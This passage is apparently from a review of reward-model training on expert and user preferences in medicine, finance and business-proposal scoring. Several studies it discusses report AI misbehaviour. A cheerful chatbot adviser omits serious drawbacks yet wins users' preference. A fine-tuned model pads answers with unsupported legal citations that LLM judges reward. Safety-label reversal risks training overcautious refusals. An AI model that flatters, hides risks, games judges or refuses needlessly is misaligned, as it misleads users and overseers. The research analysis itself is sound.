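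Several of the paper's statements about models also conflict with its own numbers. It says that some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every model has a positive average for harmlessness, and only QwenVL Max, which ranks ninth, has a negative average for accuracy. A figure shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation calculated from the table is about −0.06, or practically no relationship. The highest harmlessness failure rate in the table is 18.0%, yet a separate analysis reports 22.0% for short questions and 36.9% for long ones. No average of the models in the table could be that high, so the two analyses must use different ratings.

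The conclusion compares the top model's 18.0% with the 7.2% of a "more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in clinicians' preferences, and its margin of error overlaps the leader's. If clinicians' votes favoured unsafe models, we would expect it to rank lower.

One result fits the paper's argument better. Among short answers, the models clinicians preferred also tended to be rated more accurate (rank correlation 0.62), but among long answers there was no relationship (0.01). Clinicians may find errors harder to spot in long answers, or the presentation may distract them. This is weak evidence, because there were about a dozen models and each answered different questions.

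The warning against using a preference leaderboard to judge safety is still right, for the simpler reason that Bradley–Terry scores are relative. If every model became equally more dangerous, the votes and the ranking could stay the same. Even perfect raters could not certify a model as safe just by choosing the better of two answers, so developers also need failure rates on a common set of questions.

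### Reversing votes that contradict the ratings

Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the votes to make the leaderboard reflect safety. If a clinician chose answer A but rated answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count B as the winner. When they refit the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking changed, and several of the more conservative models moved up.

The same rule could prepare labels for a reward model. In each reversed pair, training would penalise the model for giving the higher score to the answer that the clinician had rated less safe or less accurate. Reversing these votes is better justified than Movva and colleagues' reversal of votes against refusals, because the clinician who cast each vote also supplied the grounds for reversing it.

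Contradictions affect 4.0% of comparisons for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy, so the rule would change between 4.0% and 6.1% of the votes (roughly 210 to 315 pairs), depending on how often the two overlap. Changing so few votes can still matter if they share a pattern, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing fewer than 1% of Arena's votes. But the rule doesn't change ties, which make up most of the votes that the paper calls non-informative.

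Some of the reversals would also be hard to defend. SafeDPO, a related method described in *Suan* (2026), reverses a pair only when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. The table shows both rules applied to invented ratings, with harmlessness listed first and accuracy second. For SafeDPO, an answer counts as unsafe if either rating is −1 or lower.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Rule of Elhassan and colleagues | SafeDPO's rule |
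|---|---|---|---|
| −2, +1 | +1, +1 | Reverse | Reverse |
| +1, +2 | +2, +2 | Reverse | Keep |
| +1, +2 | +2, +1 | Reverse | Keep |
| −2, −2 | −2, −2 | Keep | Keep |

Both rules correct the first case, in which the clinician chose a dangerous answer over a safe one. In the second, both answers are safe, and the clinician may have had a good reason to prefer the one with a minor flaw. In the third, reversing the vote makes the less accurate answer the winner, but the rule would also have reversed a vote for that answer. The rule is illogical here because it overturns the clinician's choice, whichever answer that was, whenever harmlessness and accuracy conflict.

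Neither rule works for the last case, in which both answers are equally dangerous. One still counts as the winner, and training will raise its score relative to the other. A developer could drop such pairs or use a reward with a safety veto, like one described later.

Reversal also discards the size of the difference. After it, a pair in which the ratings differ by four points counts exactly as much as one in which they differ by one. *BSO* (2026) describes an alternative that relabels each pair according to a combined score:

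combined score = helpfulness − λ × harm

Here λ sets how much extra helpfulness is needed to offset one more unit of harm. With a moderate λ, a slightly riskier answer can still win if it is much more helpful, while a dangerous one loses. The developer has to choose λ, but can at least state and defend the choice.

A reversed label also applies to the whole answer, so if the safer answer is shorter and less complete, the reward model may learn to prefer short, incomplete answers. This could encourage excessive caution, especially if clinicians tend to rate cautious answers as harmless. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* reports a similar trade-off between detecting harmful requests and avoiding wrongful refusals. Training on safety signals improved detection by up to 42%.

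A second clinician could provide a better check on the correction by reading the contradictory pairs without seeing the vote or the ratings. At MedArena's average of 2.5 minutes per pair, even 315 pairs would take about 13 hours. A developer can't judge the correction by comparing the new labels with the ratings that produced them, because agreement will rise even if some of those ratings were entered by mistake.

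## What investors and financial analysts prefer

On MOOVE, the only check on a clinician's vote was the same clinician's ratings. Finance has a more independent check. Professional standards require investment advice to suit the client's circumstances, so researchers can compare how much people like an adviser with how well the advice suits their circumstances.

### A cheerful adviser and a cautious one

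Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investing. Each played a fictional investor described in a short profile. For example, one investor wanted regular dividends from well-established companies, while another looked for undervalued companies and could tolerate short-term price swings. The adviser was a chatbot running on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Participants then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each.

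A financial expert had scored every stock from 0 to 3, giving one point for each of the investor's three main preferences that the stock met. The measure of advice quality was the rank correlation between the participant's ranking of the stocks and the expert's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

In one half of the study, 31 participants (after exclusions) tried two versions of the adviser without knowing how they differed. The researchers had told one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious, reserved and somewhat anxious. After participants talked to the extroverted adviser, their rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.12, compared with 0.26 after the conscientious one. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, by 5.46 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.005).

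One possible reason is that the extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser emphasized a stock's attractions and skipped serious drawbacks. Seven participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

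The evidence that users preferred the extroverted adviser is stronger than the evidence that its guidance was worse. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between the average correlations of 0.12 and 0.26. With only four stocks to rank, luck has a large effect on each person's correlation. If people ranked at random, the gap between two averages of about 30 people each would have a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the observed gap of 0.14. They claim in the abstract that satisfaction and emotional trust were higher for the extroverted adviser, but the difference in satisfaction was not significant, and the difference in trust was significant only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well.

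The other half of the study gives firmer evidence that users are poor judges of advice. Its 29 participants compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that didn't. When the personalised adviser had recorded most of the preferences correctly, participants' rankings correlated significantly better with the expert's than they did with the other adviser (0.48 against 0.11). When it had recorded them badly, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks. Overall, participants were about equally willing to use the two advisers (5.48 and 5.31). Takayanagi and colleagues' conclusion that users can't tell good advisers from bad ones may be too strong, because most of the average ratings were slightly higher for the better adviser and 29 people are too few to detect a small difference.

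### What a reward fitted to these users would learn

Suppose a developer used the participants' ratings to train a reward model. What it learned would depend on which question the ratings answered:

| Measure | Conscientious | Extroverted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to use this adviser | 4.89 | 5.46 | +0.58 |
| Satisfied overall | 5.27 | 5.58 | +0.31 |
| Gave good suggestions | 5.42 | 5.54 | +0.12 |
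| Provided the financial knowledge needed | 5.69 | 5.65 | −0.04 |
| Agreement with the expert's ranking | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.14 |

A reward fitted to the first row would score the extroverted adviser 0.58 points higher than the conscientious one. Training a chatbot on that reward would make it more like the extroverted adviser, even though that adviser's users made choices that fitted their investors' needs less well.

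The ratings also don't show whether users liked the extroverted adviser for its cheerful tone or because it didn't mention drawbacks, since it always did both. A reward model trained on those ratings could end up encouraging both. Testing a third adviser that was cheerful but mentioned every serious drawback would help to separate them. If users liked it just as much, a developer could keep the tone without losing the warnings.

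Asking participants a different question might be an easier remedy. They rated the two personalities almost equally on whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed. In the other half of the study, this was the only question on which the personalised adviser scored significantly higher. A reward fitted to the answers to this question would not have favoured the worse adviser in either half. But this pattern comes from picking one of seven questions after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Participants also had no money at stake, and people might value warnings more when they could lose their own savings.

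### Willingness and capacity

The expert's scores count how many of an investor's preferences a stock meets, which is only part of what makes advice suitable. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) explains that suitability standards require advisers to assess both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it. Willingness covers the client's investment objectives and attitude to risk, while capacity depends on their financial resources, how long the money can stay invested and how soon they may need cash.

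A client can be willing to take investment risks without being able to afford the losses. For example, a 68-year-old might describe herself as an aggressive investor but need most of her savings within three years. A portfolio made up mostly of stocks matches her stated preference, but a fall in the market could leave her without money she needs. If two chatbots advised her and one recommended a cautious portfolio, she might well vote for the other.

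Ross and Lo tested whether language models weigh such facts. They invented 1,000 clients with varied ages, incomes, savings, debts, attitudes to risk and investment periods, combined so that these facts were almost unrelated, as Slovic had done with his invented companies. Four OpenAI models each built every client a portfolio from 20 products, such as index funds, bonds and savings accounts. Ross and Lo then applied policy capturing to the language models instead of to experts. For each type of investment, they fitted a simpler model that predicted the recommended percentage from the client's facts, and calculated each fact's share of the total predictive weight.

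The table shows the share that belonged to the client's self-reported risk tolerance:

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Risk tolerance mattered more than any other fact for both stocks and bonds in every model. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. The newer models relied on risk tolerance less than GPT-4o did, and web search had mixed effects.

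These shares can make the other facts look less important than they are. Ross and Lo used one of two kinds of fitted model. In one of them, the random forest, the weights measure how much of the variance each fact explains. Slovic found with his brokers that shares of variance exaggerate the gap between major and minor factors. If risk tolerance had 88% of the weight and age had 4%, the effect of age would be about a fifth as large as that of risk tolerance, not 1/22 as large.

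Relying heavily on one fact can be reasonable. Whether the client had an education goal carried 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's advice on tax-advantaged accounts. The product list included a college savings plan, so a good adviser would probably rely on that goal too. According to Ross and Lo, an earlier study by Fieberg and colleagues also found that risk tolerance dominated models' advice and considered this broadly appropriate.

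The objection is weaker for stocks, because capacity should limit how much risk a client takes. One simple rule that respects both is to take the lower of the two:

suitable risk = min(willingness, capacity)

If willingness and capacity to take risk are each scored from 1 to 4, the 68-year-old might have a willingness of 4 and a capacity of 1. Her portfolio should then have a risk of 1, the lower of the two scores. An adviser that mirrors her stated preference gives her 4, and one that averages the two scores gives her 2.5. If willingness and capacity vary independently and over the same range across clients, the recommendations of an adviser that uses the lower score would depend equally on both. The standards don't prescribe this formula, but it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would depend almost entirely on the client's stated attitude.

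Self-reported risk tolerance is also an unreliable guide to investors' willingness to take risks. Ross and Lo cite evidence that investors overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and that people answer the same question about it differently at different times. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks when they told the adviser what they wanted.

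Suitability can be used to test a reward model even though, as Ross and Lo acknowledge, it doesn't determine a single correct portfolio. A developer could score the same stock-heavy portfolio for two clients who differ only in when they need the money. If the score hardly changes, the reward model doesn't account for capacity for risk, even if it predicts clients' votes very well.

Scoring the adviser's explanation alone would not be enough. Two LLM judges found GPT-5.4's reasoning better tailored to the client with web search than without it in 37% of cases, worse in about 3%, and tied in the rest. But with web search, its portfolios became more similar across clients (average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical).

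### From experts' guidance to a rubric for each question

Professional analysts can check details that most clients can't, such as whether a figure comes from the right quarter. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company LinqAlpha that turns analysts' standards into rubrics for financial research questions. Experts wrote the standards down as ten general principles, so they didn't have to be inferred from choices. The principles require, for instance, that an answer use the correct company and period and that an investment view include the strongest case against it.

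The system has three stages. In the first, language models use the principles to write reusable criteria for 200 common tasks, and experts remove duplicate or unnecessary tasks. In the second, a model separates a new question's general task from details such as companies and dates, and looks for a matching task in the collection. In the third, one model researches the correct values and drafts a rubric, and a model from another developer reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Neither model may use sources published after a set date.

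The system allocates points as follows:

1. Before any research, a program divides 100 points equally among the things the question asks for. Three requests would get 34, 33 and 33 points.
2. If facts or a calculation can settle a request, the answer gets all of its points, or half of them if the rubric also checks supporting steps. Those steps share the other half.
3. If a request calls for judgment and more than one conclusion could be right, the main conclusion gets 6/13 of the points. The supporting evidence and reasoning share the remaining 7/13.
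4. A reviewing model may then split or merge items and move points. The program accepts its changes only if the points still add up to 100, the requested results keep more than half of them, each change corrects a material defect, and a fresh session of the reviewing model approves the new version.

One question asked for the average share of capital spending that the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse devoted to its Bubba's 33 brand over the last five reported quarters. Because the question contains a single request, the first draft of the rubric put all 100 points on the final answer, 11.8%. The reviewing model flagged that someone who did everything right except for one slip in arithmetic would score zero. The final rubric gives 60 points for the answer, 20 for choosing the right five quarters and averaging their shares, and 20 for working out the figures for the fourth quarter of 2024,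 which the company had not reported separately.

Finding the correct values to put in a rubric was important. On one benchmark, the rival system Qworld covered 92% of the requirements in expert-written rubrics, compared with 78% for FinAutoRubric. When a match also had to include the value the expert expected, Qworld's share fell to 24% and FinAutoRubric's to 61%. FinAutoRubric's ranking of answers was also closer to the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.62 against 0.42). If a rubric requires "the correct average" without giving the value, 11.8%, the grader has to find the number and may accept a plausible wrong answer.

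### What three analysts wanted from a rubric

Lee and colleagues asked three experienced analysts to compare the generated rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions from three public benchmarks. Without being told which was which, the analysts chose the rubric they would rather grade with. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of the 135 judgments and the expert rubric in 21, with 7 ties. All three agreed on 23 questions, always preferring the generated rubric. A majority preferred the expert rubric on five questions.

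One reason for caution is that the analysts work for the company that built the system. Another is that the generated rubrics divided 100 points into tenths while the expert ones used whole numbers, so an analyst who had seen the company's format before could have recognised it.

On average, two analysts gave the same verdict 67% of the time, barely more than the roughly 66% expected by chance given how often the generated rubric won. They largely agreed that the generated rubrics were better overall, but not on which questions were exceptions.

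Their written reasons show that the three analysts, whom the paper calls A, B and C, had different standards:

- Analyst A wanted a rubric to stay close to the question and put most of the weight on the final answer. On five questions, A preferred the expert rubric, objecting that the generated one gave too many points to inputs and intermediate calculations or added inputs that the question didn't ask for.
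- Analyst B wanted points to reflect importance. B complained that an answer that stopped halfway, and was therefore useless to the reader, could still earn half the points on one expert rubric.
- Analyst C wanted credit for each step, so that a grader could see where a mistake occurred and one error wouldn't wipe out the rest. C preferred the expert rubric for the Texas Roadhouse question because the generated one couldn't show which quarter had gone wrong.

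Analysts A and C also disagreed on how exact a number must be. Analyst C liked the generated rubrics' margins of error, but Analyst A thought a 1% margin was too wide for a question about a company's fiscal year. A 52-week fiscal year has 364 days, so an answer that wrongly used 365 would be off by only 0.3% and would pass.

They agreed more about badly distributed points. All three criticised a generated rubric that gave half its points for the name and start date of a new chief executive, although most of the question was about the share price. Dividing points equally before the research probably makes such imbalances more likely, and the reviewing model did not correct this one.

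The reasons are informative, but they are not a pure record of the analysts' thinking, because Analyst C used an AI assistant to draft the wording. The preferences were C's own. At least three of the expert rubrics contained factual mistakes, and the analysts' choices didn't always reflect them. One rubric counted head-office costs and the costs of opening new restaurants in a measure of Shake Shack's profit that excludes both. Analysts A and C noticed, but B judged the two rubrics on their weighting and preferred the one with the mistake.

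### Whose standard, and on what date?

Lee and colleagues argue that no single set of rubrics can serve every financial institution. Firms follow different compliance rules, have access to different data, and define risk and materiality (whether a fact is important enough to affect a decision) differently. An answer based on licensed data might be the best one at a firm that pays for the data but unusable at a firm that doesn't. The correct figures also change as companies publish new results. If someone asked about Texas Roadhouse's last five quarters without giving a date, 11.8% would be right in early January 2026 but could be wrong once the company reported its next quarter.

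This is a problem for pooling analysts' preferences in one reward. Suppose one answer to the Texas Roadhouse question gives only the correct 11.8%, while another shows the right method but makes an error at the end. The generated rubric gives them 60 and 40 points. A rubric closer to C's taste, with 20 points for the result and 80 for the steps, would give them 20 and 80. Averaging the two rubrics produces scores of 40 and 60, which reverses the ranking preferred by anyone who cares mainly about the result. If half the votes came from analysts like A and half from analysts like C, each answer might win half the time, and a Bradley–Terry model would give both the same score. As with Slovic's two stockbrokers, the pooled policy would not match any individual analyst's.

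A dataset of analysts' votes should therefore record who voted, for which institution and on what date. A developer could then share the criteria that hardly vary, such as correct arithmetic, and fit separate weights for the rest. However, Lee and colleagues did not test their claim about institutions. They used only one company's guidance, and all three analysts worked there. Their review does show that analysts can differ considerably even within one firm. They also did not use the rubrics to train a model, a step covered in a later section.

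### When language models supply the preferences

None of these studies collected professionals' direct choices between two answers, as MedArena and MOOVE did. The closest is a small test by Lee and colleagues based on ProfBench, a benchmark in which experts graded three answers to each of ten finance tasks, which yields at most 30 pairs. FinAutoRubric's rubrics scored the two answers differently in 26 pairs, and in 22 of those the answer with the higher rubric score also had the higher expert grade.

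*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of professionals to create preference data. The 2,138 questions about financial regulation came from the public records of two European supervisors, which also contain the official answers. Two language models answered each question, and three LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance and the quality of legal citations.

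The judges agreed much more on accuracy than on citation quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 for accuracy and from 0.01 to 0.41 for citation quality. This is probably because they could compare an answer's conclusion with the official one but did not have the text of the laws. If an answer cited an article that the official answer didn't mention, a judge had to rely on memory or on how convincing the citation looked.

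Rakhmasari and colleagues kept only the 359 pairs in which all three judges preferred the same answer overall and at least one preferred it strongly. This removes many doubtful pairs, but it doesn't solve the problem with citations. The overall score averages all four criteria, so judges can prefer the same answer while disagreeing completely about its citations.

The team made the rejected answers worse by inserting wrong laws, wrong articles or invented claims, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting pairs. They tested it on 100 new questions. The judges scored its answers, and a program compared each answer's citations with those in the official answer. The resulting F1 score is high only if the answer includes most of the official citations and few others.

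| Training | Judges' overall score (1 to 5) | Citations per answer | Citation F1 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | – | 0.245 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 2.28 | 5.1 | 0.181 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.09 | 1.6 | 0.229 |

The model that imitated the preferred answers got the highest score from the judges and the lowest from the program. It wrote longer answers with about three times as many citations, and the judges' scores for citation quality rose by 0.42 points. F1 somewhat underrates long lists, because it counts a valid citation as wrong if the regulator didn't use it. But Rakhmasari and colleagues report that most of the extra citations were unsupported.

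One question was whether a rule on strong customer authentication, an extra identity check for payments, applies when a credit line covers the payment. The official answer is yes, which one model gave in 24 words with one citation. The model that imitated preferred answers wrote 415 words with seven citations, claimed that the rule didn't explicitly address the case, and suggested asking the regulator. The judges gave the longer answer a higher score for citation quality.

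## Experts scoring business proposals: when stated criteria do not help

FinAutoRubric builds its rubrics on principles that financial experts wrote down, which assumes that experts can describe the standards they apply. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on business proposals. In most cases, a language model became worse at predicting experts' scores when it was given those experts' own descriptions of how they score.

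The proposals came from a 2025 competition in which AI systems suggested products based on patents. Nine experts, three in natural language processing and six from the IT industry, scored proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity (whether the product meets a real business need), market size and competitive advantage. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for these dimensions. Innovativeness has five levels, from a well-known application to a potentially groundbreaking idea, and the other dimensions have four.

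After scoring, each expert filled in a questionnaire about their professional background and their criteria for each dimension. They also scored several example proposals and explained their reasoning.

### Fitting a model to one expert

Lin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, predict each expert's scores in four ways:

- Zero-shot prompting gives the model the proposal and the competition's description of the dimension.
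- Few-shot prompting adds a small number of proposals with the expert's scores.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on such examples. The team used LoRA, which leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and trains two small tables, B and A, whose product is added to it: W + B × A.
- Model editing changes W directly. The team used AlphaEdit, which belongs to a family of methods for correcting single facts. It looks for a change Δ that produces the desired output for an example but leaves other knowledge alone, so that (W + Δ) × k = W × k for inputs k that represent that knowledge.

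A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. The last two columns show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the editing text included more than the expert's background.

| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuning | Editing with background | Criteria added | Criteria and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 42% | 34% | 34% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
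| B | 23% | 44% | 44% | 32% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2% | 11% | 29% | 23% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9% | 30% | 46% | 20% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 18% | 23% | 22% | 23% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15% | 23% | 28% | 28% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15% | 19% | 31% | 32% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14% | 30% | 33% | 34% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14% | 22% | 34% | 39% | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16% | 27% | 33% | 29% | −3.2 | −5.1 |

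Without examples, the model's agreement with the experts varied widely. It matched 2% of Expert C's scores and 34% of Expert A's. If the experts used the scales that Hirota and colleagues describe, random guessing would match about 24% of scores, so the model did worse than guessing for most experts.

The table doesn't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that editing works for experts who already score much as the model does, while those whose scores differ more need fine-tuning. Editing produced no gain for Expert A, whose scores were closest to the model's, but a 24-point gain for Expert I. Expert D was the second hardest to match at first but reached 46% with fine-tuning, the highest figure in the table.

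The methods can be compared only approximately, because they were probably not all tested on the same judgments. Expert C's percentages are consistent with a test set of 55 judgments for few-shot prompting and fine-tuning, but 43 for the other two methods.

### What the stated criteria did

Adding stated criteria to the background raised accuracy for one expert, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for seven, by up to 13.34 points. Adding the experts' reasoning as well raised accuracy for one, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for seven.

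These changes rest on few judgments. Expert G's figures are consistent with a test set of 60, with correct predictions falling from 19 to 11. Expert C's drop is one judgment out of 43. If criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time.

The choice of editing run may add more noise. Editing with background averages 29.4% in the table, but no fixed number of edits averages more than 25.4%, so Lin and colleagues probably report the best run for each expert. That would let chance affect every comparison. The evidence that the criteria did not help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

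### Why the criteria might not have helped

Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgment is tacit, meaning experts can apply it but not put it into words. Older evidence for this comes from investors. In *A Lack of Insight*, Zacharakis and Meyer (1998) used policy capturing on venture capitalists and then asked them how much weight they had given each piece of information. The investors judged consistently but described their own policies poorly, and their insight into those policies declined as they received more information. The brokers in Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman's experiment had a similar difficulty.

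The experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may also have described a standard they didn't yet have when they scored the proposals. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded, and some went back to revise earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts who had set criteria in advance also adapted them after seeing outputs. Lin and colleagues collected criteria only once, so their data can't be used to distinguish tacit knowledge from later rationalisation. They would need to collect criteria before and after scoring and test which version predicted the scores better.

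A criterion can also be sincere and accurate but too vague to determine a score. In an example from Hirota and colleagues, two LLM judges scored a proposal to customise electronic medical records for different hospital roles. One was given examples scored by a particular expert, and the other was given examples scored by other experts. Both treated the idea as a plausible extension of existing technology, but the first gave it 2 for innovativeness, matching that expert's score, and the second gave it 4. The judges applied different thresholds for how novel an idea must be to earn a high score, and written criteria often don't specify that threshold.

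*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem in essay marking. LLM judges seemed to apply the rubric literally, while human raters compared each essay with what language learners usually write.

Model editing may also explain why the stated criteria did not help. It is a method for correcting facts and may be a poor way to teach a rule. Lin and colleagues never tried putting the criteria in a prompt. Findeis and colleagues showed with reversed choices that written principles can work in a prompt, although an algorithm had derived those principles from the choices themselves.

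A prompting experiment could compare an expert's examples alone, the same examples with that expert's criteria, and the same examples with another expert's criteria. If the other expert's criteria worked as well as the expert's own, the model would not be using what was specific to that expert's criteria.

The model's size may also matter, but Lin and colleagues tested only one model. Hirota and colleagues tested models of up to 235 billion parameters. Agreement with experts stayed near zero on many dimensions when the models had only the shared rubric, so size alone doesn't make a rubric sufficient. Hirota and colleagues did not test experts' individual criteria.

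The available data allow a partial check on the strict scoring rule, which counts only exact matches. Before editing, 46% of predictions fell within one point of the expert's score, and editing raised this to 58%. Random guessing on a four-level scale would come that close at least half the time, so the strict rule doesn't explain the model's poor initial results. The added criteria might have made some large errors smaller without improving exact accuracy, but Lin and colleagues don't report the within-one-point figures for the versions that used them.

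### Which dimensions were easier to match

Editing helped much more on some dimensions than on others. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which Hirota and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini examples of an expert's scores and measured its agreement with that expert using Krippendorff's α (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Dimension | Llama before editing | Best average after editing | GPT-5 mini's agreement (α) |
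|---|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2% | 44.5% | −0.01 |
| Market size | 20.2% | 41.2% | 0.26 |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 37.6% | 0.08 |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7% | 12.9% | −0.12 |
| Need validity | 4.1% | 8.9% | 0.40 |
| Innovativeness | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.23 |

Lin and colleagues think the first three were easier because an expert can judge them mainly from the proposal's text. Market size fits this explanation poorly, since they list it elsewhere among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge.

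A program that always gave an expert's most common score would be right at least 25% of the time on a four-level scale and at least 20% on a five-level one. The edited model hadn't learned to do even this on the last three dimensions, so its low scores there are weak evidence of how subtle the experts' judgments were.

GPT-5 mini did best on need validity, where Llama nearly always failed. It did no better than chance on technical validity, Llama's best dimension. The measures differ in that α corrects for experts who give almost everything the same score. Even so, the difficulty of a dimension seems to depend heavily on the model and the method.

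### Scoring the same proposals three months later

Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point, and 37.5% rose by one point. The paper doesn't report the number of cases, and these percentages could come from as few as eight.

If the figure is representative, it limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose both of an expert's scores for a proposal are independent draws from the same probabilities p. They match with probability Σp², while a model that always picks the likeliest score is right with probability max p, and

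Σp² ≤ max p ≤ √(Σp²)

With self-agreement of 37.5%, the best possible accuracy is between 37.5% and 61%. Fine-tuning's 46% accuracy for Expert D looks much better compared with that range than with 100%.

Lin and colleagues call the changes temporal drift, but ordinary inconsistency would look the same. Rescoring after a few days as well as after three months would help tell them apart, because a changing standard should produce larger differences over the longer interval.

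### Does the form of the question matter?

Some inconsistency may come from scoring itself, because an expert has to decide what a 3 means as well as how good the proposal is. Comparing proposals avoids the first decision, but it can change what experts pay attention to.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and direct comparisons of the same general-purpose answers. The order implied by the ratings, counting ties, differed from the direct comparison in 58% of 500 cases judged by people. Part of this disagreement is noise, because the answers in these cases tended to be close in quality. But sometimes raters gave a higher score to the answer with more information, then preferred the more accurate one when comparing the two directly.

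The difference carried over to reward models, and which one looked better depended on how people judged the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference answer, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

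Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested both formats with experts. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in their genre, choosing a winner or a tie on each dimension.

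| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W, 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| All five experts gave the same verdict on a pair | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total working time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

For the second row, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. This test is fairer because the first row's comparison-based rankings use about 24 comparisons per painting, while its rating-based rankings use only one rating. Comparisons still did better. Experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, and comparisons removed that source of disagreement. Some of the advantage may come from practice, since everyone had already rated the paintings.

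However, three experts' ratings took about a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. The ratings also matched the ranking from the full panel's ratings more closely (a correlation of 0.91) than the one expert's comparisons matched the ranking from the full panel's comparisons (0.86). This is partly because three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does.

Ratings also supply an absolute scale, which comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons for the order and ratings for the scale. They chose up to six anchor paintings for each genre and dimension, favouring those whose ratings the experts agreed on most. They then calculated Elo scores, which rise after a win and fall after a loss, with larger changes for surprising results. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards the value implied by its rating:

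new score = old score + 0.15 × (target − old score)

An anchor with a target of 1,500 that had drifted to 1,600 would return to 1,585. A final formula converted all scores to the 1-to-5 scale. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties produced almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.995). Both methods used the same comparisons and anchors, so their agreement shows that the choice of ranking method hardly affects the ranking, but it is not evidence that the experts were right.

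Agreement also doesn't show whether the experts applied the same standard in both formats. Researchers could test this directly with Zhao and colleagues' data by fitting a separate regression for each format that predicts overall quality from the other four dimensions, and comparing the weights.

Higher agreement can come from a shared bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed LLM judges more in comparisons than in ratings. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that speech judges' preference for louder recordings was also more visible in comparisons. Experts may not share these biases, but high agreement doesn't rule them out.

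### What to do when experts disagree

Averaging the experts' scores is the simplest option. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) explains that combining judges cancels their errors to the extent that those errors are independent. If four experts have independent errors of the same size, averaging cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. It doesn't remove errors they share, and the pooled standard may be one that nobody holds, as with Slovic's two brokers. Subtracting each expert's usual score first is an easy way to correct for strictness, provided that the experts saw proposals of similar quality, but it doesn't resolve differences in how they rank the proposals.

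Hirota and colleagues found little agreement among the experts. Among those in natural language processing, α ranged from −0.23 for need validity to 0.48 for market size. Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed more about which proposals were above average, but the measure of overlap they used isn't corrected for chance. Two people who each picked half the proposals at random would score about 0.33 on it.

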